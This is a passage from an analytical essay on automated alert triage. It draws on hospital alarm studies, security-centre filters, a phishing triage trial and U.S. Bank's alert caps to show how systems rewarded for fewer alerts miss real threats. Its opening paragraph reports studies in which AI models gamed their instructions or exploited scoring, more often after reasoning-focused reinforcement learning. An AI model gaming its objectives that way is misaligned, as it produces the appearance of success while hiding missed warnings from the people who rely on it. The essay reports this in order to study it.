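Every model gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, though not necessarily in the two that resemble triage. In four pairs of open models, the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the increase averaged 43% on non-coding tasks and was far larger on coding tasks. Much of the extra training used maths and coding problems, so a model may learn to exploit scores before anyone uses it to triage alerts.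 Telling a model not to exploit the setting reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it.

### Would users punish a missed message?

One objection is that a filter that aims to satisfy users should learn not to hide important messages, because people are furious when it does. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes Paula, an invented business owner in a test for AI assistants, who repeatedly turns strict email triage on and off. She turns it on after missing a supplier's invoice and paying a late fee, then again after missing a deadline and nearly missing a message about a bank loan. Messages about her child's tuition must always get through. Paula cares a great deal about missed messages, but she also misses them when the filter is off, which supports having one.

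Her complaints would reach the filter's maker quickly, because the misses bring fees and deadlines. Even so, ordinary ratings are too small to correct the threshold. Suppose users discover a share $d$ of the real warnings that the filter hid, and give a thumbs-down for each. Hiding an alert now scores $-dp$ on average instead of 0, so it beats showing the alert when

$$-dp > 2p - 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{2+d}.$$

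If users discover every miss, the threshold falls only from 0.5 to about 0.33. To lower it to the owner's 0.001, each discovered miss would have to count as 998 thumbs-down ratings. If users discover only 2% of misses, each discovered miss would have to count as 49,900.

Losing a user after a serious miss is a much bigger penalty than a thumbs-down. A company that tracks lost customers over months may therefore learn more from misses than one that counts daily ratings, but only if it can trace the departure to the message the product hid.

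Ratings of real conversations suggest that users give lower ratings when they recognise harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, including some that could have distorted users' judgment or led them to act against their own values. Users rated these potentially harmful conversations above the baseline. Ratings fell below the baseline when users had actually acted against their values or judgment, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Some users who sent messages drafted by the chatbot regretted it immediately, whereas most of those who adopted false beliefs kept them. Someone whose filter has hidden a warning is arguably more like the second group, since they wrongly believe that nothing needs their attention.

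The user also has to discover a mistake before the product stops collecting feedback on it. An unpaid invoice usually produces a reminder within weeks, but Priority Inbox's window closed after days, so by its formula a first reply prompted by that reminder would come too late to train the model. The loss from a data theft may also fall on customers who never used the filter and cannot rate it.

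## Triage systems in use in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals have struggled with too many alerts for decades. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Most of these alerts need no action, and researchers have tried to measure how they affect patient care.

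### Harm from too many hospital alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, collected 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. According to its *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), 80 of them ended in death. The true number is probably higher because reporting is voluntary. The causes included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off, poor settings, and alarms that nobody could hear, so these deaths aren't all evidence for having fewer alarms.

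In *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the patient's monitor had produced more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

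*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017), a larger study by the same group, recorded 11,745 alarms from 100 children. Only 50 of the alarms needed action. Unlike in the earlier study, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours didn't predict how quickly nurses responded. Nurses took about ten minutes on average, but only about one minute when the alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They also responded about twice as fast if the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment. Slow responses may therefore partly reflect nurses' own triage. The evidence that most bedside alarms are useless is stronger than the evidence that useless alarms slow responses to real ones.

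Clinicians also override many medication alerts, prescribing the drug despite the warning. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that they overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. A filter that predicted these overrides would save them a lot of reading.

### Filters trained on overrides

Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues (2022) built a filter for medication alerts in *The Potential for Leveraging Machine Learning to Filter Medication Alerts*. They used 3.5 million alerts that one Utah health system had shown its staff in 2019 to train models to predict which ones users would ignore. When required to keep 99% of the alerts that users had acted on, the best model would have cut the number of alerts by 54%. They tested the filter on past records, so it did not hide any alerts from staff.

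The published figures imply that users acted on about 9% of the alerts. Over the year, the filter would have hidden about 1.9 million alerts, including roughly 3,000 that users would have acted on. But if users were wrong to ignore just 1% of the hidden alerts, the filter would have hidden about 19,000 more alerts that needed action, and the test would have counted them as successes.

An override is weak evidence that an alert was wrong. The log records an override when a doctor clicks through a drug interaction warning because it is the tenth that hour. It also records one when the warning was useful and the doctor overrode it after deciding to order extra blood tests.

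Nanji and colleagues had reviewers judge a sample of overrides, and the reviewers found only 53% appropriate. Clinicians overrode 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function and 77% of warnings about allergies, so a filter trained on overrides would treat the two kinds almost identically. But the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, and only 12% of the kidney ones. At those rates, clinicians wrongly dismissed more than two thirds of all kidney warnings.

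Some of these mistakes harm patients. *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) covered 2,448 overridden alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate, a much higher share than in the outpatient study. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Hospitals could train a filter on reviewers' judgments instead, but experts would have to read thousands of patient records to make those judgments.

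### Bedside alarms that experts checked

Expert labels are easier to get for some bedside alarms because the monitor's recording often shows whether the alarm was right. Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues had experts review 5,386 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 43% were false (*Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias Using the Arterial Blood Pressure Waveform*, 2008). Their filter compared each alarm with the patient's blood pressure. If a monitor signals that the heart has stopped but the blood pressure still rises and falls with each beat, a loose electrode is a more likely explanation.

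The filter suppressed 60% of the false alarms. It lost no true alarms in four of the five categories, but it suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Aboukhalil and colleagues could count these losses because the experts had judged every alarm, including the ones that the filter would have silenced. (A public competition on bedside alarms in 2015 also used expert labels.)

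Hospitals that actually silence alarms usually have less evidence to rely on. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot on one cardiac unit where staff changed the monitors' default settings, without machine learning. Audible alarms fell by 89%. The unit recorded no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac arrest or similar danger fell by half. These results are encouraging, but such emergencies are rare on a single unit, so a short pilot could easily miss a small increase in risk. Nobody reviewed every alarm that would have sounded under the old settings.

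### AACT, a filter that learns from analysts

In security, the equivalent of an override is an analyst's decision to close an alert. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a filter that learns from these decisions. The security company Sophos runs the filter in the service that monitors its customers' networks. Two of the three authors work at Sophos, so the results are the vendor's own figures.

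AACT predicts how likely an analyst would be to open an investigation into an alert. It relies heavily on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimates this rate by sending analysts a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts that AACT would have closed. It also removes AACT's closures from the training data, which avoids the worst of the one-sided feedback described earlier. Sophos sets the threshold according to how many missed alarms it considers acceptable, so AACT isn't rewarded only for closing alerts.

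Turcotte and colleagues describe 1.36% as less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, but the total is still large. Analysts had investigated about 13% of the alerts in a separate six-month set from Sophos. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of roughly 417,000 such alerts.

Most of these closures probably did little harm. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the same incident had set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. The two incidents it missed entirely were discovered later, and both misses resulted from analysts' labelling mistakes. Sophos could trace only the misses it knew about, so there may be others that this count leaves out.

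Analysts also judge whether the sampled alerts were closed correctly. If an analyst reviews an alert from a real attack and sees nothing wrong, the closure counts as correct. The 1.36% is therefore the rate at which AACT closes alerts that Sophos's analysts would have investigated, and the rate at which it closes real attacks could be higher. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that labelling mistakes can significantly affect the model, though they say customers report most of them in time for the next round of training.

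AACT could make unfamiliar alerts look safer than they are. When a customer has never had a certain kind of alert, AACT sets its past investigation rate to zero, the same value it would have if analysts had dismissed every earlier example. The model also uses the time since that kind of alert last appeared, so it can learn to treat new kinds differently. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a prior estimate instead of zero would be more principled.

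In a test on past Sophos data, AACT could remove 34% of alerts with a false negative rate of 1.5%. The test excluded 728,834 alerts that AACT had already closed in live use, because no analyst had judged them. If those alerts count as removed, the reduction rises to 74%, but the 1.5% false negative rate still covers only the alerts that analysts saw.

AACT was tested on a public dataset of simulated attacks, with labels that came from records of the attacks rather than from analysts. It removed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of those from attacks. Its miss rate at Sophos may differ, because the threshold and the kind of alert were different.

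### What agreement with analysts hides

Some vendors report how often their software agrees with human analysts instead of how often it misses attacks. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* gives the fullest account of the vendor figure mentioned earlier. Stellar Cyber describes the results as an independent study, but they come from reports that its customers submitted after trying the product. The software evaluated 138,475 alerts, so a 99.7% agreement rate leaves about 415 disagreements. The announcement doesn't separate needless escalations from missed attacks.

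The totals are also hard to reconcile. The announcement puts the closures at 64% of the 138,475 alerts, or about 88,600. The company's other published figure is 8,047 closures, which is 64% of only about 12,600 alerts. If the agreement rate covers just those 12,600, there were about 38 disagreements instead of 415.

Even a complete list of disagreements would omit the attacks that the software and the analysts both missed. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of real attacks. If 1% of Stellar Cyber's 138,475 alerts, or about 1,385, were real attacks, analysts with that catch rate would miss between 138 and 208 of them. Software that copied the analysts exactly would miss the same attacks and score 100% agreement. Software that made no mistakes would score at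 most about 99.9%, because each attack it caught and the analysts missed would count as a disagreement.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports some reasons for such disagreements between analysts in a working security centre and an AI assistant that drafts reports for them. On seven tickets, the assistant concluded that the activity was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the assistant, though an agreement rate would count all seven against it. In that case, the assistant had treated a reference in the alert's documentation as evidence about the computer concerned. In other cases, the analysts closed the ticket because the network had already blocked the traffic.

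Other summary scores also leave room for missed attacks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested a team of language-model agents on several thousand investigations from working security centres. Their results table gives a false positive rate of 14.2%, down from 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. For alerts that needed action, it gives an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real:

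$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An F1 of 0.78 means a recall of 0.64 if every escalation was correct, and a higher recall, up to 1, if some were not. The system may therefore have missed anywhere from none to just over a third of the alerts that needed action.

### When software tells analysts that an email is safe

Agreement between analysts and the software also means less if analysts see its verdict before they decide. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. The claim probably comes from a trial at Microsoft, where the ratio was 2.7.

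Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own product on emails that its employees had reported as suspicious. He recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails to classify. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, with its suspected phishing emails at the top of the queue. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, without any AI. (The remaining 59 got the AI's ordering without knowing it.)

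The AI had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. He changed the verdict on real phishing emails to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. He also relabelled some harmless emails as malicious.

| Analysts' errors | With AI verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed phishing that the AI called malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Missed phishing that the AI called safe | 46% | 17% |
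| Flagged harmless emails that the AI called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged harmless emails that the AI called safe | 14% | 35% |

A "safe" verdict made analysts much less likely to raise false alarms and much more likely to miss phishing. Both effects were statistically significant, but the corresponding effects of "malicious" verdicts were not. Each analyst saw only one phishing email that the AI had wrongly labeled "safe", so the 46% and 17% represent about 26 and 9 people. Queue order may also have contributed to the misses, because analysts who saw the AI's verdicts never had these emails among their first five.

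Relying on the AI was partly sensible. Bono had accurately told those analysts that its "safe" verdicts were right 95% of the time. They earned four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email harmless earned more points on average whenever the probability of phishing was below 20%. Given only a "safe" verdict, that probability was 5%. An analyst who wanted points therefore needed strong evidence before overruling the AI. If missing an attack had been as harmful as in the earlier example of maintenance logins, the same analyst should have flagged the email.

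Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges safe, so analysts don't see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice because analysts would mostly agree with the AI. With a perfect AI and the trial's 12% share of phishing, analysts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. Sorting the emails and skipping the ones marked safe accounted for 83% of the improvement.

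In the trial, analysts who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught 54% of the phishing emails. If nobody reads the emails the AI marks safe, the organisation misses all the phishing among them. Bono simulated an AI that catches 80% of phishing, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Out of 1,000 reported emails, about 119 would be phishing, and the AI would mark about 24 of those safe. Analysts who read all 881 emails in the safe pile would catch about 13 of the 24. This would take them about 26 hours, or two hours for each phishing email caught, and they would wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. (This uses 1.8 minutes per email. Bono's table gives the unit as seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.) Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does, which the trial didn't measure.

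With the 80% AI, the average recall of analysts plus software was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the difference at 4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. He concluded that the AI raised productivity without reducing protection, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. His estimate also exceeds the 3 points he gave as an example of an acceptable difference.

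The result on "safe" verdicts also raises a question about AACT, whose interface shows analysts a threat score for each alert and the reasons for it. If analysts see the low scores of the alerts in the audit sample, they may agree too readily that AACT was right to close them, which would make the 1.36% too low. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether Sophos hides the scores during the audit.

### Rare misses in deployment data

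Filters like these handle a large share of alerts. *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes one with thousands of customers that cuts false alerts by more than 82%. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, Microsoft's Triage Agent handles about 80% of the alerts from Defender, the company's security product. But Ndichu and colleagues classify only a small subset of their 87 core studies as evidence from production or the field.

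Deployment data measure saved work well, because every closed alert adds to the count. Recall, the share of real alerts that the system catches, is much harder to measure because real alerts are few. Microsoft's AI caught all 11 phishing emails in Bono's collection, but an AI that catches only 80% of phishing emails on average would also catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

Even millions of alerts may include very few examples of a rare kind. The six-month Sophos dataset had 1.2 million alerts in 4,002 categories. The least common 1,756 categories shared just 0.2% of the alerts, an average of between one and two each. Some of these categories are formatting errors, so the true number of rare kinds is smaller. If 13% of the alerts in these categories were worth investigating, as in the rest of the dataset, AACT could close every one of them and its overall false negative rate would rise by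 only 0.2 percentage points. AACT could therefore have an overall false negative rate of 1.36% and still miss nearly all the real alerts of the rarest kinds.

Investigators can find more missed threats by checking evidence that the first tool didn't use. The security company Intezer, which sells AI triage, reported on 25 million alerts, according to The Hacker News. It scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The security software on those machines had already marked about 1,300 of them (51%) as dealt with. This suggests that a tool's own records can miss many of its failures, though calculating a miss rate would also require the total number of alerts the software had marked as dealt with.

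The article's main claim is less useful because its figures don't match. It says that an average organisation has 450,000 alerts a year and that 1% of them, "roughly 54", are real threats that nobody investigates, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The 1% may instead refer to confirmed incidents, since the report found that nearly 1% of those began as low-severity alerts. In that case, 54 missed threats would imply about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, a number the article doesn't give.

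The known misses also do not appear to result from rewarding systems for fewer alerts. Sophos traced its two missed incidents to bad labels, and the Utah filter inherits doctors' mistakes even with a strict limit on lost alerts.

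## Organisations that rewarded fewer alerts: a bank's record and analysts' accounts

An American bank limited its alerts for years to save on staff, and the government later published what the bank had missed as a result. US law requires banks to watch for money laundering. A bank that has reason to suspect a transaction of $5,000 or more must file a suspicious activity report, which law enforcement can use. Software raises alerts about unusual activity, and the bank's investigators decide which ones to report. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces these rules.

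FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, then one of the country's largest banks, restricted its alerts until 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), dated the same day, gives the government's allegations in more detail. The bank admitted some of the facts as part of the settlement.

### A fixed number of alerts a month

U.S. Bank's monitoring software had two parts. Security Blanket scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer and added up the scores every month. The other part was 22 rules, called Queries, for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, starting with the highest scores. A risk-based system would instead raise an alert whenever a score passed a certain level. The bank also capped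 the number of alerts from the six Queries that raised the most.

When the number of alerts is fixed, an account can go without an alert just because other accounts score higher. Suppose 600 accounts a month have scores high enough to deserve a look. Investigators see all of them if the limit is 1,500, but miss 100 if it is 500. If the bank then grows until 900 accounts deserve a look, they miss 400 under the same limit of 500. U.S. Bank lowered its limit while it was growing, from 1,500 Security Blanket alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

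The bank also had a 90-day rule, under which no Query could raise a second alert on an account within 90 days of the first, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a report. The rule hid activity in accounts that the bank already had some reason to distrust. According to FinCEN, a review of just three Queries found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the figure for 2013 at "as many as 6,000". Several of these alerts may have concerned the same account, so the number of separate cases was probably smaller.

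The bank set these limits according to the size of its staff. For much of the period it had between 25 and 30 investigators, and it paid them so far below the market rate that competitors kept hiring them away. One employee noted that the number of Query alerts the staff worked depended increasingly on staffing levels alone, and called this "a risk item". In December 2009, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and would have to review more alerts.

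The limits had some justification. It makes sense for a bank with only 30 investigators to start with the highest scores, and lifting the limits without hiring anyone would mainly have lengthened the queue. The bank already had alerts that nobody read. A June 2013 review of wire transfers found that more than 57,000 customers had set off alerts (possibly with some duplicates) and that staff had examined fewer than 100 of them.

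But the bank chose how many investigators to employ. Another 500 Security Blanket alerts a month would have given each of 30 investigators about 17 more to review. A consultant later estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the monthly limit at 1,000 instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had to review up to 16,500 more alerts over that period, or about 29 for each additional report.

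### Testing below the limit

A bank can check whether a limit is too strict through below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of alerts from just below the limit as if the system had raised them normally. If hardly any lead to a report, the limit is probably reasonable, but if many do, the bank should raise more alerts. The method supplies some of the labels that one-sided feedback leaves out, though only for alerts close to the limit.

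U.S. Bank ran such tests on its Queries from 2007. In November 2011, its staff concluded that over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Department of Justice instead gives a range of average rates, from 30% to 80%.

Either figure is very high for alerts that the bank normally ignored. By the threshold formula $p < c/M$, ignoring an alert with a probability of 0.5 makes sense only if the harm from missing a reportable transaction is less than twice the cost of the investigation.

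The 50% applies only to alerts near the limit, which were among the highest-scoring alerts the bank ignored. Later reviews of other samples mostly found lower shares.

| Review | What reviewers examined | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's tests, year to November 2011 | Transactions just below the Query limits | 50% on average |
| Consultant, Queries | 68 accounts below the limits in 2013 | 38% |
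| Consultant, Security Blanket | 97 accounts below the limit | 22% |
| Look-back reviews | 24,179 new alerts on past transactions | 9% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. The first is the share that led to a report, while the consultant counted accounts whose unusual activity had no reasonable explanation. The last divides 2,121 late reports by the number of alerts, and it understates the share of suspicious alerts if some reports covered several alerts. The look-backs also included transactions that the bank had missed for reasons other than the limits. Still, multiplying all the suppressed alerts by 50% would probably greatly overestimate the number of missed reports.

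### How the bank dealt with the results

Some employees wanted to respond to the tests by reviewing more alerts, but the bank stopped testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests kept showing a problem it was failing to address. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had written in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should investigate more alerts because of the results.

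Ending the tests lowered $d$, the probability in the earlier calculation that the organisation discovers a missed alarm. The bank kept missing the same kinds of transactions, but its own records contained less evidence of them.

Managers also hid the alert caps from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had warned several times against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses. The chief compliance officer, who had a reason to keep the warning quiet, reviewed a draft and removed the references to the caps.

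The OCC had also criticised the bank since 2008 for not having the software independently validated. In response, the employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself, and a colleague signed it after reading it and finding that it made sense. The employee told this colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that he would be "sufficient" until a regulator forced the bank to hire them.

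The bank kept the limits despite warnings from staff and five years of test results. It began to fix the problem in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

### Late reports and penalties

The bank then searched past transactions for activity it should have reported. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 accounted for 987 of them. The other 541 came from a review of Queries for September 2015 to February 2016, more than a year after the bank started to correct its limits, so 987 is the safer figure for the effect of the caps.

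Even that number may be too low or too high. The look-backs covered only part of the time that the limits were in force, so the full total was probably higher. But these reports record suspicions rather than proven crimes, and a bank under a regulator's order has a strong reason to report doubtful cases that it might not have reported before.

FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. It agreed to treat this as paid once the bank had paid the Treasury $70 million and its parent company had met the terms of a deal with prosecutors, which included forfeiting $528 million. The OCC imposed a separate penalty of $75 million. These sums also covered failures other than the alert limits, so they don't show how much the limits alone cost the bank. For example, the bank had failed to monitor money transfers that non-customers made through its branches, and it had put the wrong names on about 5,000 reports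 of cash transactions.

In 2020, FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had told him that the monitoring system was inadequate because of the caps.

### Limits set by people

Software ranked the accounts, and people decided how far down the ranking investigators would look. No model learned to hide alerts, so this case is an example of the configuration route described at the start.

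The managers were also less innocent than the conscientious manager in the earlier example. FinCEN found that the bank had broken the law wilfully. In civil cases under this law, "wilfully" covers reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so the finding alone doesn't establish a bad motive. But the managers who hid the limits from a regulator evidently knew the limits would be hard to defend.

The case documents how an organisation can behave when fewer alerts save it money. The bank began harmlessly enough, by accepting the limit a vendor recommended. Keeping that limit then saved money on salaries every month, while most of the harm from unreported money laundering fell on people outside the bank. When an audit measured the harm, the bank found it cheaper to end the audit than to hire more investigators. An organisation could end an unwelcome audit of an AI filter for the same reason. Regulators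 might find it harder to reconstruct what happened, because a learned filter could suppress alerts on the same accounts without anyone writing down a numerical limit.

FinCEN says it had already told the industry that basing alert caps on staff numbers was reckless. Its director, announcing LaFontaine's penalty, said the agency encourages new technology to fight money laundering, "but technology must be used properly". The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to make U.S. Bank meet FinCEN once a year for two years, to justify its staffing and identify the independent tests of how it raised, investigated and disposed of alerts. Regulators could ask the same questions about a learned filter.

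### What analysts say about false alarms

Interviews with security analysts cover more workplaces than an enforcement case, but they depend on what people know and are willing to say. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) began with an online survey of 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four didn't.

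Five analysts agreed that the tools often missed attacks, six disagreed and nine chose the neutral answer. They may well have been less sure about missed attacks because they never see most of them, whereas every false alarm takes up their time. An organisation that asks its analysts what is wrong with its triage will probably hear much more about noise than about misses, even when the misses do more harm.

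The survey was too small to establish how common these views are. The 21 follow-up interviews came from seven security centres, five of which sold monitoring to other organisations. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, partly because it is hard to get time with analysts who are assessed on how many tickets they close each day. Studies of such targets may therefore under-represent the analysts most affected by them.

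An earlier study seems to contradict the survey. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers from security operations centres (SOCs), none of whom considered false positives a major problem. Their most common complaint was that they couldn't see enough of the network they were meant to protect. One manager had no full inventory of the organisation's equipment, and another received alerts from devices that his centre had never agreed to monitor.

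The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distinguished false alarms from the benign triggers described earlier. An analyst who spends the day dismissing benign triggers could truthfully say that false positives aren't a major problem. Five participants in Kokulu and colleagues' study did worry about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alert data. Better records of the network would help with both complaints, because an analyst who knows what a machine is for can dismiss a benign trigger quickly without guessing.

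Both studies begin with the Target breach, which is a poor example of bad triage software. The detection tool raised an alert, and a team in Bangalore escalated it to the main security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alert, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. The first stage of triage worked, so a filter that passed on the same alert would not have prevented the breach by itself.

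### Ticket counts and good judgement

Analysts and managers disagree about how to measure their work. Kokulu and colleagues found a gap of about 30 percentage points or more between the two groups on this subject and on two others, the functions of their tools and the speed and automation of responses. The study had only 18 participants, so two or three people could account for a gap of that size. Kokulu and colleagues conclude that common measures, such as the number of incidents and the average response time, are poor indicators of success because incidents differ so much in severity.

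Gwavava and Morin ranked 11 student analysts at one university centre on how fast they resolved tickets, how many they handled, how many of those were severe, and how little time they spent on false positives. The centre's manager separately rated each student on nine qualities. The student who came tenth on the ticket measures came second in the manager's ratings, and one who tied for second on the measures came ninth in the ratings. Across all 11 students, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation works out at about −0.06, where 1 would mean an identical order.

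One student resolved tickets fastest and spent the least time on false positives, but handled fewer severe tickets than most. Gwavava and Morin suggest that this student may have been choosing easy tickets. Time spent on false positives is also a weak measure because it depends on the analyst's own verdict. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a real attack in ten seconds, it is recorded as a false positive handled quickly.

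This is weak evidence that ticket targets cause missed attacks. The study didn't count wrongly dismissed alerts. The manager rated qualities such as teamwork, curiosity and openness to feedback, and a student could score poorly on these but still be excellent at spotting intruders. Gwavava and Morin infer that analysts have an incentive to pursue the figures, but they didn't compare how the students worked with and without them.

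In their field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a genuine problem and why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

Like the agreement rates that vendors report, the 83% doesn't show how many real alarms the employees would have dismissed. The missing justifications matter more for AI triage. An auditor often has only the analyst's notes, and poor notes make it hard to tell a sound dismissal from a lucky one. A filter trained on dismissals learns from both kinds equally. However, the study is small and covers a single centre, and experienced people in many fields make good decisions that they can't explain well.

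### What the UK's cyber agency would measure instead

Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned about closure-time targets, says analysts in badly measured centres call themselves "ticket monkeys" and face blame when they miss real attacks. His advice is an expert's judgement based on experience, not on a measured effect, but it is consistent with the reasoning about incentives above and with analysts' complaints in interviews.

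He thinks a security centre should report only how quickly it detects and responds to attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he accepts that a manager may track ticket numbers to monitor the service from week to week, but he would not report them outside the centre, and arguably not to the analysts either. That is a sensible response to Goodhart's law, since people who never see a measure are less likely to work towards it. The same precaution is harder to take with software, because hiding ticket numbers from analysts doesn't help if engineers tune a filter until those numbers fall.

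Average time to detect leaves out attacks that nobody detects, so a centre that misses most attacks but quickly catches the obvious ones can report an excellent figure. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* (2026) reports that Chismon recommends adding simulated attacks because real ones should seldom get far enough inside a well-defended organisation to provide much data. A red team attacks covertly, as a real intruder would. In a purple team exercise, the attackers don't try to stay hidden, so they have time to cover more routes into the network. The organisers know when each simulated attack began, so they can count the ones that the centre missed.

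He also suggests judging analysts' knowledge by the threat reports they have read and acted on, the training they have completed and the documentation they have written. These would make poor targets, because an analyst under pressure could easily do more of all three without getting better at finding attacks. He also values hunts, in which analysts think of a plausible attack and search the logs for signs of it. Most hunts find nothing, but the analysts learn about attack techniques and can propose new alerts. A centre that rewarded closed tickets would have little reason to spend time on hunts.

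Chismon also wants less noise. He advises centres to review rules that raise too many false positives, and to keep "hard thresholds for false positive rates" when deciding whether a new rule is suitable. This works well for rules that waste time on trivial matters, but a single threshold for every rule doesn't account for how much harm a missed attack would do. If a rule detected the odd-hours logins in the earlier example, 99 out of 100 of its alerts would be false. It would fail almost any such threshold, even though the owner would want a person to read every alert.

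## Objectives that price missed alarms or set a floor under recall

Hard limits on false alarms, like the ones Chismon recommends for new rules, do not stop missed alarms from increasing. A score that also penalises each missed alarm can limit both kinds of error. An organisation can also set a recall floor, which is the minimum recall a triage system must reach before any saving in work counts. Penalties have been used for longer than recall floors, and researchers working on bedside heart monitors have used the same penalty since 2015.

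### A competition with a fivefold penalty

That year PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, held a public competition to reduce false alarms in intensive care. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, asked entrants to do this "with minimal or no effect on true (vital) alarms". They supplied recordings of 1,250 alarms from four hospitals, covering five dangerous heart rhythms. Teams could study 750 of the recordings. The organisers kept the other 500 hidden and used them to score each program:

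$$S = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + 5\,FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true alarms the program kept, $TN$ the false alarms it suppressed, $FP$ the false alarms it kept and $FN$ the true alarms it suppressed. Without the 5, the score would be the share of alarms the program judged correctly. If a program gave no answer for a recording, the organisers counted the alarm as kept, so a crash couldn't suppress an alarm.

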